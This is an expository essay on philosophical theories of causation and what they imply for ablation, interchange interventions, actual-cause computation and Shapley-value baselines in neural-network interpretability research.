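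Halpern and Pass give the example of Bob, who can disarm a ticking bomb by entering a secret 100-digit code but runs away, and the bomb explodes. If it is enough that some alternative would have prevented the explosion, his running away caused it, since he could have typed the right code. If we ask instead what he would have typed had he stayed, his running away caused the explosion only if he knew the code. Halpern and Pass prefer the second verdict here, but they think the first is more reasonable for a one-digit code. An attention head's output is more like the long code. In GPT-2 small it adds 768 numbers to the residual stream, and a researcher who may choose all of them freely can probably find some combination that changes the model's answer. Finding one would show very little about what the head contributes.

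Rosella and Sprenger (2023) take a middle course in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*. They reintroduce similarity by taking a weighted average over the possible interventions, with more weight on altered models that are closer to the original. With equal weights, the claim about Y would have a probability of two thirds.

Pearl thinks the gap in his theory is a useful warning. He imagines diners who have had a terrible meal and wish they had asked their taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. Overall, drivers take 80 percent of passengers to restaurant 1 and 10 percent each to restaurants 2 and 3. These figures don't determine how passengers would divide between restaurants 2 and 3 if restaurant 1 were ruled out. An even split looks likely, but the figures would be the same if a tenth of the drivers always went to restaurant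 3 and the rest went to restaurant 1 eight times in nine and otherwise to restaurant 2. In that case, if each driver kept to their own preferences, the diners would have a 90 percent chance of ending up at restaurant 2.

To get an answer, then, we have to specify how the alternative is chosen. Random resampling has the advantage of specifying this, but which prompts we draw from matters, just as the drivers' habits do. Drawing a head's output from all prompts resembles the even split, while drawing it only from prompts with the same template resembles letting each driver decide, and the result can be quite different. If nobody can justify one policy, Pearl's structural theorist reports a range instead, which for Y in the example would be 1 to 36.

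### A rather than what?

Contrastive accounts of causation avoid the disjunction by making the alternative part of the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes accounts that add an alternative to the effect, those that add one to the cause, and Jonathan Schaffer's, which adds one to each. Weber and De Bal quote his 2005 formula, "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are sets of alternative events.

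Each way of removing a feature supplies its own C*. Zero ablation contrasts the head's output with adding nothing to the stream, and mean ablation contrasts it with the head's average output. Resampling contrasts it with a set of alternative outputs, which may differ in their effects. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, argues that a contrastive claim is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where all or none of the alternatives in C* would have led to E*. If only some of the resampled outputs change the model's answer, the set fails this condition. A researcher could restore uniformity by splitting the set, for instance into outputs that promote another name and outputs that promote none, if the results divide that way.

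### Where the two accounts agree

Structural equations and possible worlds mostly agree about if-clauses that do name particular values. David Galles and Pearl gave axioms for counterfactuals in causal models in 1998. Under one axiom, composition, setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway does not change the other variables. Replacing a head's output with that same output should therefore leave the run unchanged, and experimenters can use this to check their ablation code. Galles and Pearl argued that in models without loops, their framework imposes no restrictions beyond Lewis's.

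Halpern examined that argument in 2013 and showed that models without loops correspond to a subclass of possible-worlds models. The argument should also have covered some models with loops whose equations still have a single solution, but the correspondence does not hold for them. He traced the error to an axiom about disjunction, which Galles and Pearl had thought irrelevant because their formal language had no "or".

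Pearl also links interventions to Lewis's *imaging*, a procedure for supposing that A is 5 by moving the probability of each world where A has another value to the closest worlds where A is 5. This gives the same result as do(A = 5) on two conditions. Worlds with the same history up to the intervention must count as equally close, and they must share the moved probability in proportion to what they already had.

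The agreement also ends when one counterfactual contains another. Briggs found that the extended theory violates *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". The small model above provides an example. Suppose U is 6, so A is also 6. Then "if A were 6, then if U were 4, Y would be 4" is true, because setting A to 6 removes its dependence on U. Lowering U to 4 then changes B but not A, and Y becomes (6 − 4)² = 4. But "if U were 4, Y would be 4" is false, because A and B would both fall to 4 and Y would stay at 0. As *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* explains, this kind of failure conflicts with the usual assumption that no world is closer to ours than ours is to itself.

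Holding a feature at the value it already has does not affect the current run, but it changes how the network would respond to a different prompt.

Halpern and Pass define causation without relying on structural equations. Their definition generalises an influential one by Halpern and Pearl and works with any theory of counterfactuals. Roughly, A caused B if both are true and there is some further truth C such that, if A had been false while C stayed true, B would have been false. A must also contain nothing superfluous. The user decides which truths may serve as C. If C includes the values of the outside variables, the past stays fixed and only consequences of A can change; otherwise, A's causes may change too. A disagreement about what "without A" means therefore becomes, in part, a disagreement about what to put in C, which researchers can at least state explicitly.

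### What makes an intervention clean

James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* gives the best-known conditions for using a manipulation of X to test whether X causes Y:

1. The manipulation changes X.
2. While it lasts, X depends only on the manipulation and no longer on its usual causes.
3. The manipulation affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all.
4. It is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that works by a route not passing through X.

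The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process with no essential connection to human action.

Replacing an activation with zero, its mean or the optimal constant meets all four conditions. So does random resampling, because the draw does not depend on the current prompt. Adding noise to the original value fails condition 2, since the usual causes still partly determine the result. Paired-input ablation meets all four conditions on any single prompt but fails condition 4 over a set of prompts. Each replacement comes from a near copy of the current prompt, so it varies with everything the two prompts share. Conditional replacement fails condition 4 by design, because its values are chosen to fit the remaining features, which also affect the output.

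Retraining most clearly fails condition 3, because it can change every weight in the network. Prompt edits can fail it too. If an edit replaces a one-token name with a two-token name, every later word shifts by one position, and that shift may affect the model's output.

These conditions don't limit how unusual the resulting state can be. In normal use, A and B are always equal because U sets both. Condition 2 requires the experimenter to cut the link between U and A, so a clean intervention on A can make A and B differ. Clinical trials break such links deliberately. Doctors assign a drug at random so that taking it no longer goes along with being rich or health-conscious, and a poor patient taking the drug is not unusual. In a network, however, training may have adjusted the later layers only to states in which A and B were equal. Their response when A and B differ could be accidental, and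 an intervention can meet all of Woodward's conditions and still mostly measure that accidental response.

### Changing the input instead

If the laws are deterministic, it seems that an event could have been different only if a law had been broken or the starting point had been different. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has tried to avoid both options, but the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* finds his attempt unconvincing. For a network, a different starting point is a different input.

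Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues have formalized the second option, which keeps all the equations and lets the outside variables change. Halpern and Pass cite their argument that people reason this way when they judge causes. If A had been 4, U would have to have been 4, so B would also have been 4 and Y would still have been 0. Backtracking gives no answer for A = 5, because no ordinary input produces that value.

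Backtracking therefore never puts the network in a state that no input could produce. But as with any change of prompt, the result doesn't isolate A's effect. Backtracking again needs a measure of similarity, because many prompts might give a head the output we want to suppose. Von Kügelgen and colleagues need a probability distribution over alternative outside values, given the actual ones, to weight each alternative.

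### Taking the value from another run

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a complicated network does. Its main tool is the *interchange intervention*, which runs the network on a "base" input while setting some internal variables to the values they have when the network runs on a different "source" input. Paired-input ablation is a special case in which the source closely matches the base.

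In an example from the Stanford AI Lab tutorial, a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two, stores that sum in neuron L3, and then adds the third. On the base input (1, 3, 5), the stored sum should be 4 and the output 9. On the source input (4, 5, 6), the stored sum should be 9. If the researcher copies L3's value from the source run into the base run, the output under the suspected algorithm should be 9 + 5, or 14. An output of 14 is evidence that L3 holds the sum, and the evidence gets stronger as more pairs of inputs give the predicted result. Geiger and colleagues call the proportion of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's *interchange intervention accuracy*.

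This gives a principled reason to prefer replacement values from real runs. To compare the network with the algorithm, a researcher has to translate each value of L3 into a value of the stored sum. Geiger and colleagues build this translation from the values L3 takes on actual inputs, so a value that no input produces has no translation. If no input produces zero at L3, the algorithm makes no prediction about what happens when L3 is set to zero, and the result can't confirm or refute that the network implements the algorithm. The method also tests replacements from many source inputs instead of relying on one, though the researcher still has to choose which set of inputs to draw them from.

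Replacing a value with one from another real run solves only part of the problem of unnatural states. The new value is normal on its own, but it may never occur alongside the other values in the network. In the adding network, the swap works well because the first two numbers vary independently of the third. A stored sum of 9 with a third number of 5 is ordinary, since the input (4, 5, 5) would produce it. In the small model, A is 4 in one normal run and B is 6 in another, but no input produces both at once.

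### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their interventions show. They use Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. The first question is whether an activation correlates with refusals, the second is whether changing it changes how often the model refuses, and the third is whether changing it would have made the model refuse one particular prompt. Ablating a circuit answers the second question, about average effects, for that ablation and those prompts. It doesn't show that the circuit is *the* mechanism, since other components might be able to do the same job.

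A review of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This measures wording more than error, because the annotators assigned verbs like "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the ladder, and the papers' writers may have meant something weaker.

Joshi and colleagues also hold that claims about a single prompt under an intervention nobody has run are largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for a network's own activations, because a researcher can run the prompt again with one number changed. The warning applies more strongly to a concept such as honesty, for which nobody has an equation. Their formula for whether a component was necessary tests whether the output changes when the component's value is set to 0. They rightly say that this test requires a model of what stays fixed, but they don't explain why they chose 0.

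The blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* questions whether structural equations suit neural networks. It argues that determinism undermines *d-separation*, a rule for reading off a causal diagram which variables should be statistically independent once we know certain others. In the small model, U directly causes B, so from the diagram we would expect U to carry information about B even when we know A. But we can work out U exactly from A, so once we know A, learning U tells us nothing more about B. This is a serious problem for inferring a causal diagram from recorded activations, but it matters much less for ablation, because the weights already contain the equations. The post also objects that an interchange intervention compares two runs while Pearl's operator works on one. But the value recorded in the source run is just a number, and Geiger and colleagues define the swap as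 an ordinary intervention that uses it.

The complaint about variables is harder to answer. Structural equations require us to pick the variables in advance, but in a language model the meaningful units are unknown and often spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues allow for this by converting the activations to new coordinates, making the swap there, and converting back. The choice of coordinates can then matter as much as the choice of value. Suppose we describe the same small model by the sum S = A + B and the difference D = A − B, so that Y = D². In normal use D is always 0, and S has no effect on Y, so replacing either of them with zero, its mean or its value from another run leaves Y at 0. The methods disagreed when we removed A, but here they all give the same result, and none of them reveals that the unit compares two numbers. To see the comparison, a researcher would have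 to set D to a nonzero value, which it never has on normal inputs.

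## Actual causes when several parts could do the same work

Some ablations have no effect whichever value the researcher inserts, because another part of the network produces the same output. The *but-for test* in law has the same problem. It counts an act as the cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to repair the test with definitions of *actual causation*, the relation between a particular event and what brought it about. Under these definitions, a part can be a cause even if removing it changes nothing.

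### Two circuits that defeat the but-for test

Suppose a circuit has three variables, a, b and Y, each either 0 or 1. Y is 1 if a or b is 1, so Y = max(a, b).

Suppose the input switches on both a and b, so a = b = 1 and Y = max(a, b) = 1. If we remove either one by setting it to 0, Y is still 1. By the but-for test, neither is a cause of Y, even though Y goes off when we remove both and nothing else in the circuit could have switched it on. This is called *overdetermination*. The usual example is a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match, either of which would have been enough to start it.

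If b is instead a backup that switches on only when a is off (b = 1 − a), an input that switches on a gives a = 1, b = 0 and Y = 1. If we set a to 0, b becomes 1 and Y stays at 1. The but-for test again fails to identify a as a cause, and the mistake is worse here because a alone produced the output. This is called *preemption*, and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's example is an assassin who poisons a drink while a backup stands ready to poison it if he doesn't.

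A better replacement value would not help. In the overdetermination circuit, b keeps Y on however many other values a could take.

An ablation that changes the output is safer to interpret than one that doesn't. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) proves that any but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. A feature is therefore a cause of the output if ablating it changes the output, but it may still be a cause if the output stays the same.

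### The Halpern-Pearl conditions

Halpern and Pearl keep the idea of dependence but test for it in altered circumstances. While changing the candidate cause, we may hold some other variables fixed. The values at which we hold them are a *contingency*, and the hard part is deciding which contingencies to allow. The two published a definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. In every version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions, where X can be one variable or several:

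- **AC1.** X really had the value x, and the outcome really happened.
- **AC2.** Under some permitted contingency, changing X to some other value x′ undoes the outcome.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

AC3 stops us from saying that dropping a match and sneezing caused the fire. The versions differ only in AC2:

| Version | Values at which we may hold other variables | Further check, with X back at x |
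|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any | The outcome happens under the contingency, even if we reset any of the variables outside it to their actual values |
| Updated (2005) | Any | The same, and the outcome also happens if we apply only part of the contingency |
| Modified (2015) | Only the values they actually had | None, because the check can never fail |

In the preemption circuit, we can hold b at its actual value, 0. Setting a to 0 then gives Y = max(0, 0) = 0, and restoring a to 1 gives Y = 1. All three versions therefore count a as a cause. An experimenter can do the same in a network by freezing a later component at its value from the original run while ablating an earlier one, so that the later component can't change in response to the ablation.

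The versions give different results for overdetermination. The 2001 and 2005 versions allow b to be held at 0, although it was actually 1. Changing a then changes Y, so a is a cause, and by the same argument so is b. The 2015 version allows b to be held only at its actual value of 1, where changing a has no effect on Y. Setting both a and b to 0 switches Y off, and neither change is enough alone, so the cause is "a = 1 and b = 1" together, and a is only part of it. Halpern sees some merit in both results. The older versions fit the ordinary view that the lightning caused the fire. The 2015 version distinguishes this circuit from one that needs both inputs, where each input is a cause by itself.

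A counterexample from Mark Hopkins and Pearl shows the problem with allowing any contingency. Suppose an output is on if a and b are both on, or if c is on, and the actual values are a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. Here c alone turns the output on. But the 2001 version lets us set b to 1 and c to 0, which makes the output depend on a, so a counts as a cause. The 2005 version also requires the output to stay on when a is on, c is switched off and b is left at 0. The output turns off, so a is not a cause. The 2015 version doesn't allow us to set b to 1 at all.

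The number of joint causes can be very large. Halpern considers a vote that one candidate wins by 17 to 2. Under the two older versions, each of the 17 winning voters is a cause, and adding a third candidate for whom nobody votes makes the two losing voters causes of the victory as well. Under the 2015 version, no losing voter is part of a cause. Any 8 of the winning voters form a joint cause, because the other candidate would have won 10 to 9 if they had switched sides, and there are 24,310 ways to choose 8 people from 17. A network in which many components push towards the same answer would have a similarly large number of joint causes.

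Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a more compact summary in 2004. They give each candidate cause a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change to make the outcome depend on that candidate. In the overdetermination circuit, a and b each get 1/2. In the vote, seven others would have to switch before the outcome depended on one winning voter's choice, so each winning voter gets 1/8.

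The verdicts also depend on which variables the model includes. In the best-known example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, it has the same equations as the overdetermination circuit, so Suzy and Billy get the same verdict. Adding a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle distinguishes them, because we can hold that variable at 0 and see that the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. Similarly, a researcher who records only two attention heads and the final answer can't tell whether one head preempted the other or both determined the answer.

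A rival tradition defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome. Pearl introduced his first definition to make this precise, but Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, argues that the later revisions moved away from this idea. He combines six notions of sufficiency with two of necessity to get twelve definitions. The 2015 version is equivalent to one of the twelve, and the older two are equivalent to none. Beckers prefers a different one of the twelve. Under that definition, roughly, a set of events is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome through some chain of variables, whatever happens to the variables outside the chain. X is a cause if its actual value completes such a set and some other value would not. In both circuits, a = 1 guarantees Y whatever the value of b, and a = 0 doesn't, so a is a full cause in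 both.

This matters when one part copies another. Suppose b copies a, and Y is on if either is on. Setting a to 0 turns off both b and Y, so a is a but-for cause. Under the 2015 version, b is not part of any cause, because changing b alone does nothing and changing a is enough without b. In an example Beckers quotes, a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. The 2015 version counts only the leader as a cause of the death, while Beckers's definition includes every shooter. Under the 2015 version, a head that copies an earlier head could likewise not count as part of a cause of an output it helped to produce.

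### Some value, the average value or the least harmful one

AC2 is met if *some* alternative value would undo the outcome. Resample ablation averages over many values, and optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm. These tests can give different results for the same component.

Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and A takes each whole number from 0 to 9 equally often. The network outputs 0 if A is 9 and B is 0, and outputs 1 otherwise. In normal use, the input sets B to 1 whenever it sets A to 9, and to 0 otherwise, so the output is always 1. On the current input, A is 3 and B is 0.

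Setting A to 9 turns the output to 0, so A = 3 is an actual cause of the output being 1. Under resampling, one draw in ten is a 9, so the average change is 0.1. Under optimal ablation, any constant from 0 to 8 leaves the output at 1 on every input, so the harm is zero. Zero ablation and mean ablation also have no effect, since setting A to 0 or 4.5 doesn't change the output. Depending on the method, a researcher would list A as a cause, rank it near the bottom, or remove it from the circuit.

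Checking whether unit A could ever flip the output requires the existential test, because the other methods nearly or completely hide the one value that matters. Optimal ablation is better for finding a small set of components that can do the task on ordinary inputs, since the network can do that task with A held constant.

On any single input, the Halpern-Pearl test finds every cause that resampling finds and sometimes more, because any resampled value that undoes the outcome also satisfies AC2. But it may find far too many, since the definition lets the modeller choose which values each variable can take. If a head can take any output at all, the test has the same flaw as the rule that let Bob guess a 100-digit code. If the head can take only the values it has on real prompts, the test checks whether any of those values would undo the outcome, while resampling measures how often they would.

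### Normality and the return of ranked worlds

Equations alone can't always separate causes from non-causes. For example, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee. The man's bodyguard, as a precaution, adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison, and the man survives. Let a = 1 mean that there is no poison and b = 1 that there is an antidote. The man survives if either is 1, so this is the overdetermination circuit. The 2001 and 2005 versions therefore count the antidote as a cause of his survival, just as they count lightning as a cause of the forest fire, but most people would call only the lightning a cause.

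Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, conclude that actual causation must depend on something besides the equations. Developing an idea from Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, they rank worlds by how normal they are, where a world is an assignment of values to the model's variables. Some pairs of worlds may be incomparable. They then add a clause to AC2 requiring the world that demonstrates the dependence, which they call the *witness*, to be at least as normal as the actual one.

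The witness for the lightning is a day with neither lightning nor arson, which is more normal than the actual day, so the lightning is a cause. The witness for the antidote is a world with poison and no antidote. The poison makes this world less normal than the actual one, but the missing antidote makes it more normal, so the two worlds can't be ranked by normality and the antidote doesn't count as a cause.

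We can also use the ranking to grade causes. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, so both count as causes under the but-for test. We name the match because a world without it is far more ordinary than a world without oxygen. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, we might name the oxygen instead.

Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking resembles Lewis's but has a different use. In their account, the equations determine which counterfactuals are true, and normality determines only which of the true ones count towards a judgment about causes. They accept that this makes actual causation partly subjective and dependent on values, since "normal" can mean frequent, morally acceptable, permitted by a rule or working as designed. They argue that the equations remain objective, and that we use actual causation mainly to assign responsibility after the event, where norms are appropriate.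 *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) objects to the form of the ranking and proposes probabilities instead.

Applied to ablation, the normality clause gives a reason to avoid replacement values that put a network in states it never otherwise reaches. But for the unit that outputs (a − b)², any world with a nonzero output is abnormal, so no witness can pass and a is not a cause of the 0. The clause therefore hides the unit's comparison of its inputs, as conditional replacement does.

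Experiments provide the best evidence that normality affects causal judgment. In one by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, which Halpern and Hitchcock describe, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Each participant rated one statement, either that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did, from −3 (completely disagree) to 3 (completely agree). The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both.

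Justin Sytsma and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2010 with a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, 4.05 for the professor against 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors were also allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though the assistant's own action had not changed.

Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, explain such results by supposing that people sample alternative scenarios at random and think of normal ones more often. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turn this into a measure of causal strength. With probability p, which is higher for more normal events, a person imagines the candidate event happening and asks whether it would be enough for the outcome, given how other things usually go. With probability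 1 − p, they imagine it not happening and ask whether the outcome would then not occur, with everything else as it was.

Suppose, with made-up probabilities, that p is 0.8 for taking a pen with permission and 0.1 for taking one without. The professor scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98, and the assistant scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. If both have permission, each scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84. The professor's score falls and the assistant's rises, which matches the pattern Sytsma and colleagues found.

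In cases of overdetermination, where either event would have been enough, removing one never removes the outcome, so only the first part of the measure contributes and the score is p. The measure therefore predicts that breaking a rule should make someone seem *less* of a cause. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe call this "abnormal deflation" and found it in two studies. In a later experiment with 1,008 participants, a team that included Knobe and Icard tested cases like the pens, where the outcome needs both actions, and confirmed two more of the model's predictions. One was that breaking a norm raises a person's causal rating by more when the other person breaks one too.

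If this account is right, people judge causes by something more like resampling than a search for a value that would undo the outcome. This matters for explanations meant to match how their readers think, but much less for working out what a head in GPT-2 small contributes.

### What tests of single components miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the but-for test's weaknesses along with its strengths. Most studies ablate components one at a time. Suppose two neurons each drive a later unit almost to its maximum. Removing either one alone barely changes that unit's activation, so a search through single neurons could discard both.

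Preemption is easier to study than overdetermination, and there are already examples of it in language models, such as the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A researcher who has found one component can ablate it and look for whatever takes over. With overdetermination, there may be no first component to find, so the researcher has to search through sets of components.

Mueller also recommends the reverse experiment: injecting a high activation into an inactive component to see whether the behaviour appears. This works in the overdetermination circuit, where switching on a alone turns Y on when the input leaves both a and b off. It fails in the preemption circuit because the backup keeps Y on for every input, so injection doesn't change Y.

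It is unclear how often overdetermination hides causes in practice. Researchers can often prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, with little loss of performance, which suggests a lot of redundancy. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. When many components share the work, though, each has a smaller effect, and researchers typically drop components whose effect falls below a threshold.

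Mueller's other argument is about chains of dependence. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Lewis's 1973 definition, which counts any chain of dependences as causation, makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. The Halpern-Pearl definitions avoid this, because there is no contingency under which removing the boulder would kill the hiker.

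Circuit diagrams can lead to the same mistake. An arrow from component A to component B and another from B to the output do not show that A affects the output. We can infer that it does if B is a bottleneck, meaning that all of A's influence passes through B and A can bring about every value that B can take. Single neurons and heads rarely meet this condition, because information can take many other routes. The whole residual stream at a given layer is a bottleneck, but it mixes so many things that it explains little.

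The opposite mistake is to require every component in a circuit to affect the output. Mueller's example is Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. Marks and colleagues had traced this behaviour using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into more interpretable features. Their circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it contained nothing that fed into this feature, because their method kept only features that affected the final prediction.

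Mueller reran the method with that layer 3 feature's activation, instead of the prediction, as the target. This revealed the feature's inputs. Features in layer 0 respond to particular numbers. They feed features in layer 1 that respond to series of numbers in any order, and these feed features in layer 2 that respond to increasing series. A parallel chain starts with features that respond to all commas and narrows to features that respond to commas in lists of numbers. The new circuit also contained features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the sample of text more than the way the model counts. If researchers kept every local dependence, the circuit would soon be too large to read. This single case, with hand-labelled features, shows that requiring features to affect the output can hide how a model builds an intermediate step, but it does not show how often this happens.

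### Computing the actual causes of a prediction

Finding causes among sets of variables is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents an algorithm that gives approximate answers. It builds up candidate causes step by step and keeps only the most promising at each stage. It can handle variables with more than two values and systems with random behaviour, but it may miss causes, and the user has to supply a measure of how close each change comes to undoing the outcome.

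Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, compute all minimal causes under the 2015 definition. The candidate causes are true-or-false input features, and a causal model describes how the features affect one another. The algorithm saves time by computing upper and lower bounds on the network's output for whole groups of contingencies at once and discarding any group in which the outcome can't change.

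Their worked example is a loan applicant with high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. A network gives the applicant a default risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or above as high risk. Setting high expenses to false lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Setting negative cash flow to false isn't enough, because under the causal model this sets unsecured exposure to true, which keeps the score high. If we also hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, the score drops below 0.5, so negative cash flow is a cause too. Testing one feature at a time would have missed it, as the but-for test misses a in the preemption circuit.

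On artificial data, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 features within the 180-second limit, taking a median of 34.5 seconds with 28. Every run with 34 features timed out. Checking all the possibilities one by one was feasible only up to 20 features. Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7 percent produced more than one minimal cause, so an explanation that names a single cause would often leave others out.

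Strobel and colleagues also trained a network on quality-control data from the US food assistance programme SNAP to flag households whose benefits might contain errors. They built the causal model from the programme's regulations. Their method took a median of 4.6 seconds to find the causes for each flagged household, compared with 43 seconds for an exhaustive search. When they ignored the links between features, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9 percent of the reported causes were spurious, assuming the causal model is correct.

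The method avoids the problem of replacement values because a true-or-false feature has only one alternative. But someone had to choose the threshold for "high" expenses, and a different threshold could change which causes the method identifies. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that for continuous features, the user would first have to specify which interventions are allowed.

The size of the network made little difference to the running time, which depends mainly on the number of candidate variables. That dependence is a serious obstacle to applying the method to components. Each variable can belong to the candidate cause, be held fixed or be left alone, so 28 variables give 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small give about 5 × 10⁶⁸, even if each head has only one alternative value.

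In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) study crashes of a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. They look for the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same crash when they remove all the others. This set is sufficient for the crash, and they leave necessary sets to later work. They can remove an obstacle completely, whereas earlier studies of image classifiers used black pixels as the "neutral" alternative, and black is still a pixel value.

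Removing an obstacle sometimes made the car hit a different one, so Elimelech and colleagues count a crash as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle. With this narrower description of the outcome, a backup obstacle can't hide the original cause, because hitting it counts as a different crash.

The experiments covered 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles. An exhaustive search took a median of 64 simulation runs with 6 obstacles and 1,152 with 15. A second method uses 200 runs on random removals to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility, then tries the most responsible obstacles first. It took 237 runs with 6 obstacles and 399 with 15, so it needed fewer runs than the exhaustive search only on the more crowded tracks. Both methods found explanations of the same size, typically two or three obstacles.

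Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, average over many contingencies instead of searching for one. In their example, a bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not get her the loan, because as a man she would fail the credit check, and as a woman she would be rejected without one. But if we change her gender while holding fixed that she did not fail a credit check, she gets the loan, so her gender was the cause.

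Their method needs a probabilistic causal model that can simulate such changes, which can include neural networks. The user supplies one probability distribution over candidate causes and contingencies and another over alternative values, and the method estimates a score by sampling. Under stated conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The method gave the standard verdicts in all ten checks on a synthetic model that included overdetermination and preemption, and the team also applied it to a deployed valuation model trained on millions of data points. Sampling can still miss a dependence that appears only in rare circumstances. Unit A, which matters only at the value 9, would have a positive score, but the score could be very small if the user gives 9 little probability.

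## What proofs about Shapley values settle about the baseline

Another way to handle features that can stand in for one another is to average over many combinations of present and missing features, as the *Shapley value* does. Covert and colleagues found that it is the most popular way to summarise how removing features affects a model. Researchers often justify it with a uniqueness theorem, which shows that no other rule for dividing credit satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem is correct, but it takes as given the model's output for every possible set of remaining features, and those outputs depend on the values chosen to replace the missing features. Three later results are relevant to that choice, and at first sight they support three different answers.

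### How the Shapley value shares credit

Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 for cooperative games, in which any group of players can work together and a function v gives the amount v(S) that each group S would earn. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players and take v(S) to be the model's output when only the features in S are present. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

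φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. The second is the change in output from adding i to S. The sum is therefore the average change in output from adding i when the features are added one at a time in random order.

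Only this formula satisfies all four of these axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the output with every feature present minus the output with none.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- **Dummy.** A feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- **Linearity.** If one game is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

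In the overdetermination circuit, where Y = max(a, b) and both inputs are on, removing either input alone doesn't change Y. If a missing input counts as 0, whichever input we add first raises Y from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. This improves on removing features one at a time, but it depends on what value a missing input takes. If a missing input counted as 1, Y would be 1 throughout and both inputs would get 0.

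Every axiom is a condition on v alone, not on the model, the data or what a missing feature becomes. The same is true when the players are attention heads instead of inputs. Zero, mean and resample ablation each define a different v, and the formula applies equally to all of them.

### One coin, several divisions of credit

Let x be the input we want to explain. To calculate v(S), we keep the values in x for the features in S and need replacements for the rest. There are four main sources:

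- **A single baseline input.** The missing features take their values from one chosen reference input.
- **The marginal distribution.** They take their values from randomly drawn rows of data, whatever the remaining features are, and we average the outputs. This is resample ablation applied to inputs.
- **The conditional distribution.** This is conditional replacement, again averaged over many draws.
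- **A causal model of the world.** They take the values they would have if someone set the remaining features to their current values in the world.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the example of a model that takes two inputs and outputs the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, one fair coin toss sets both inputs, so x₂ always equals x₁. We want to explain the output at (1, 1).

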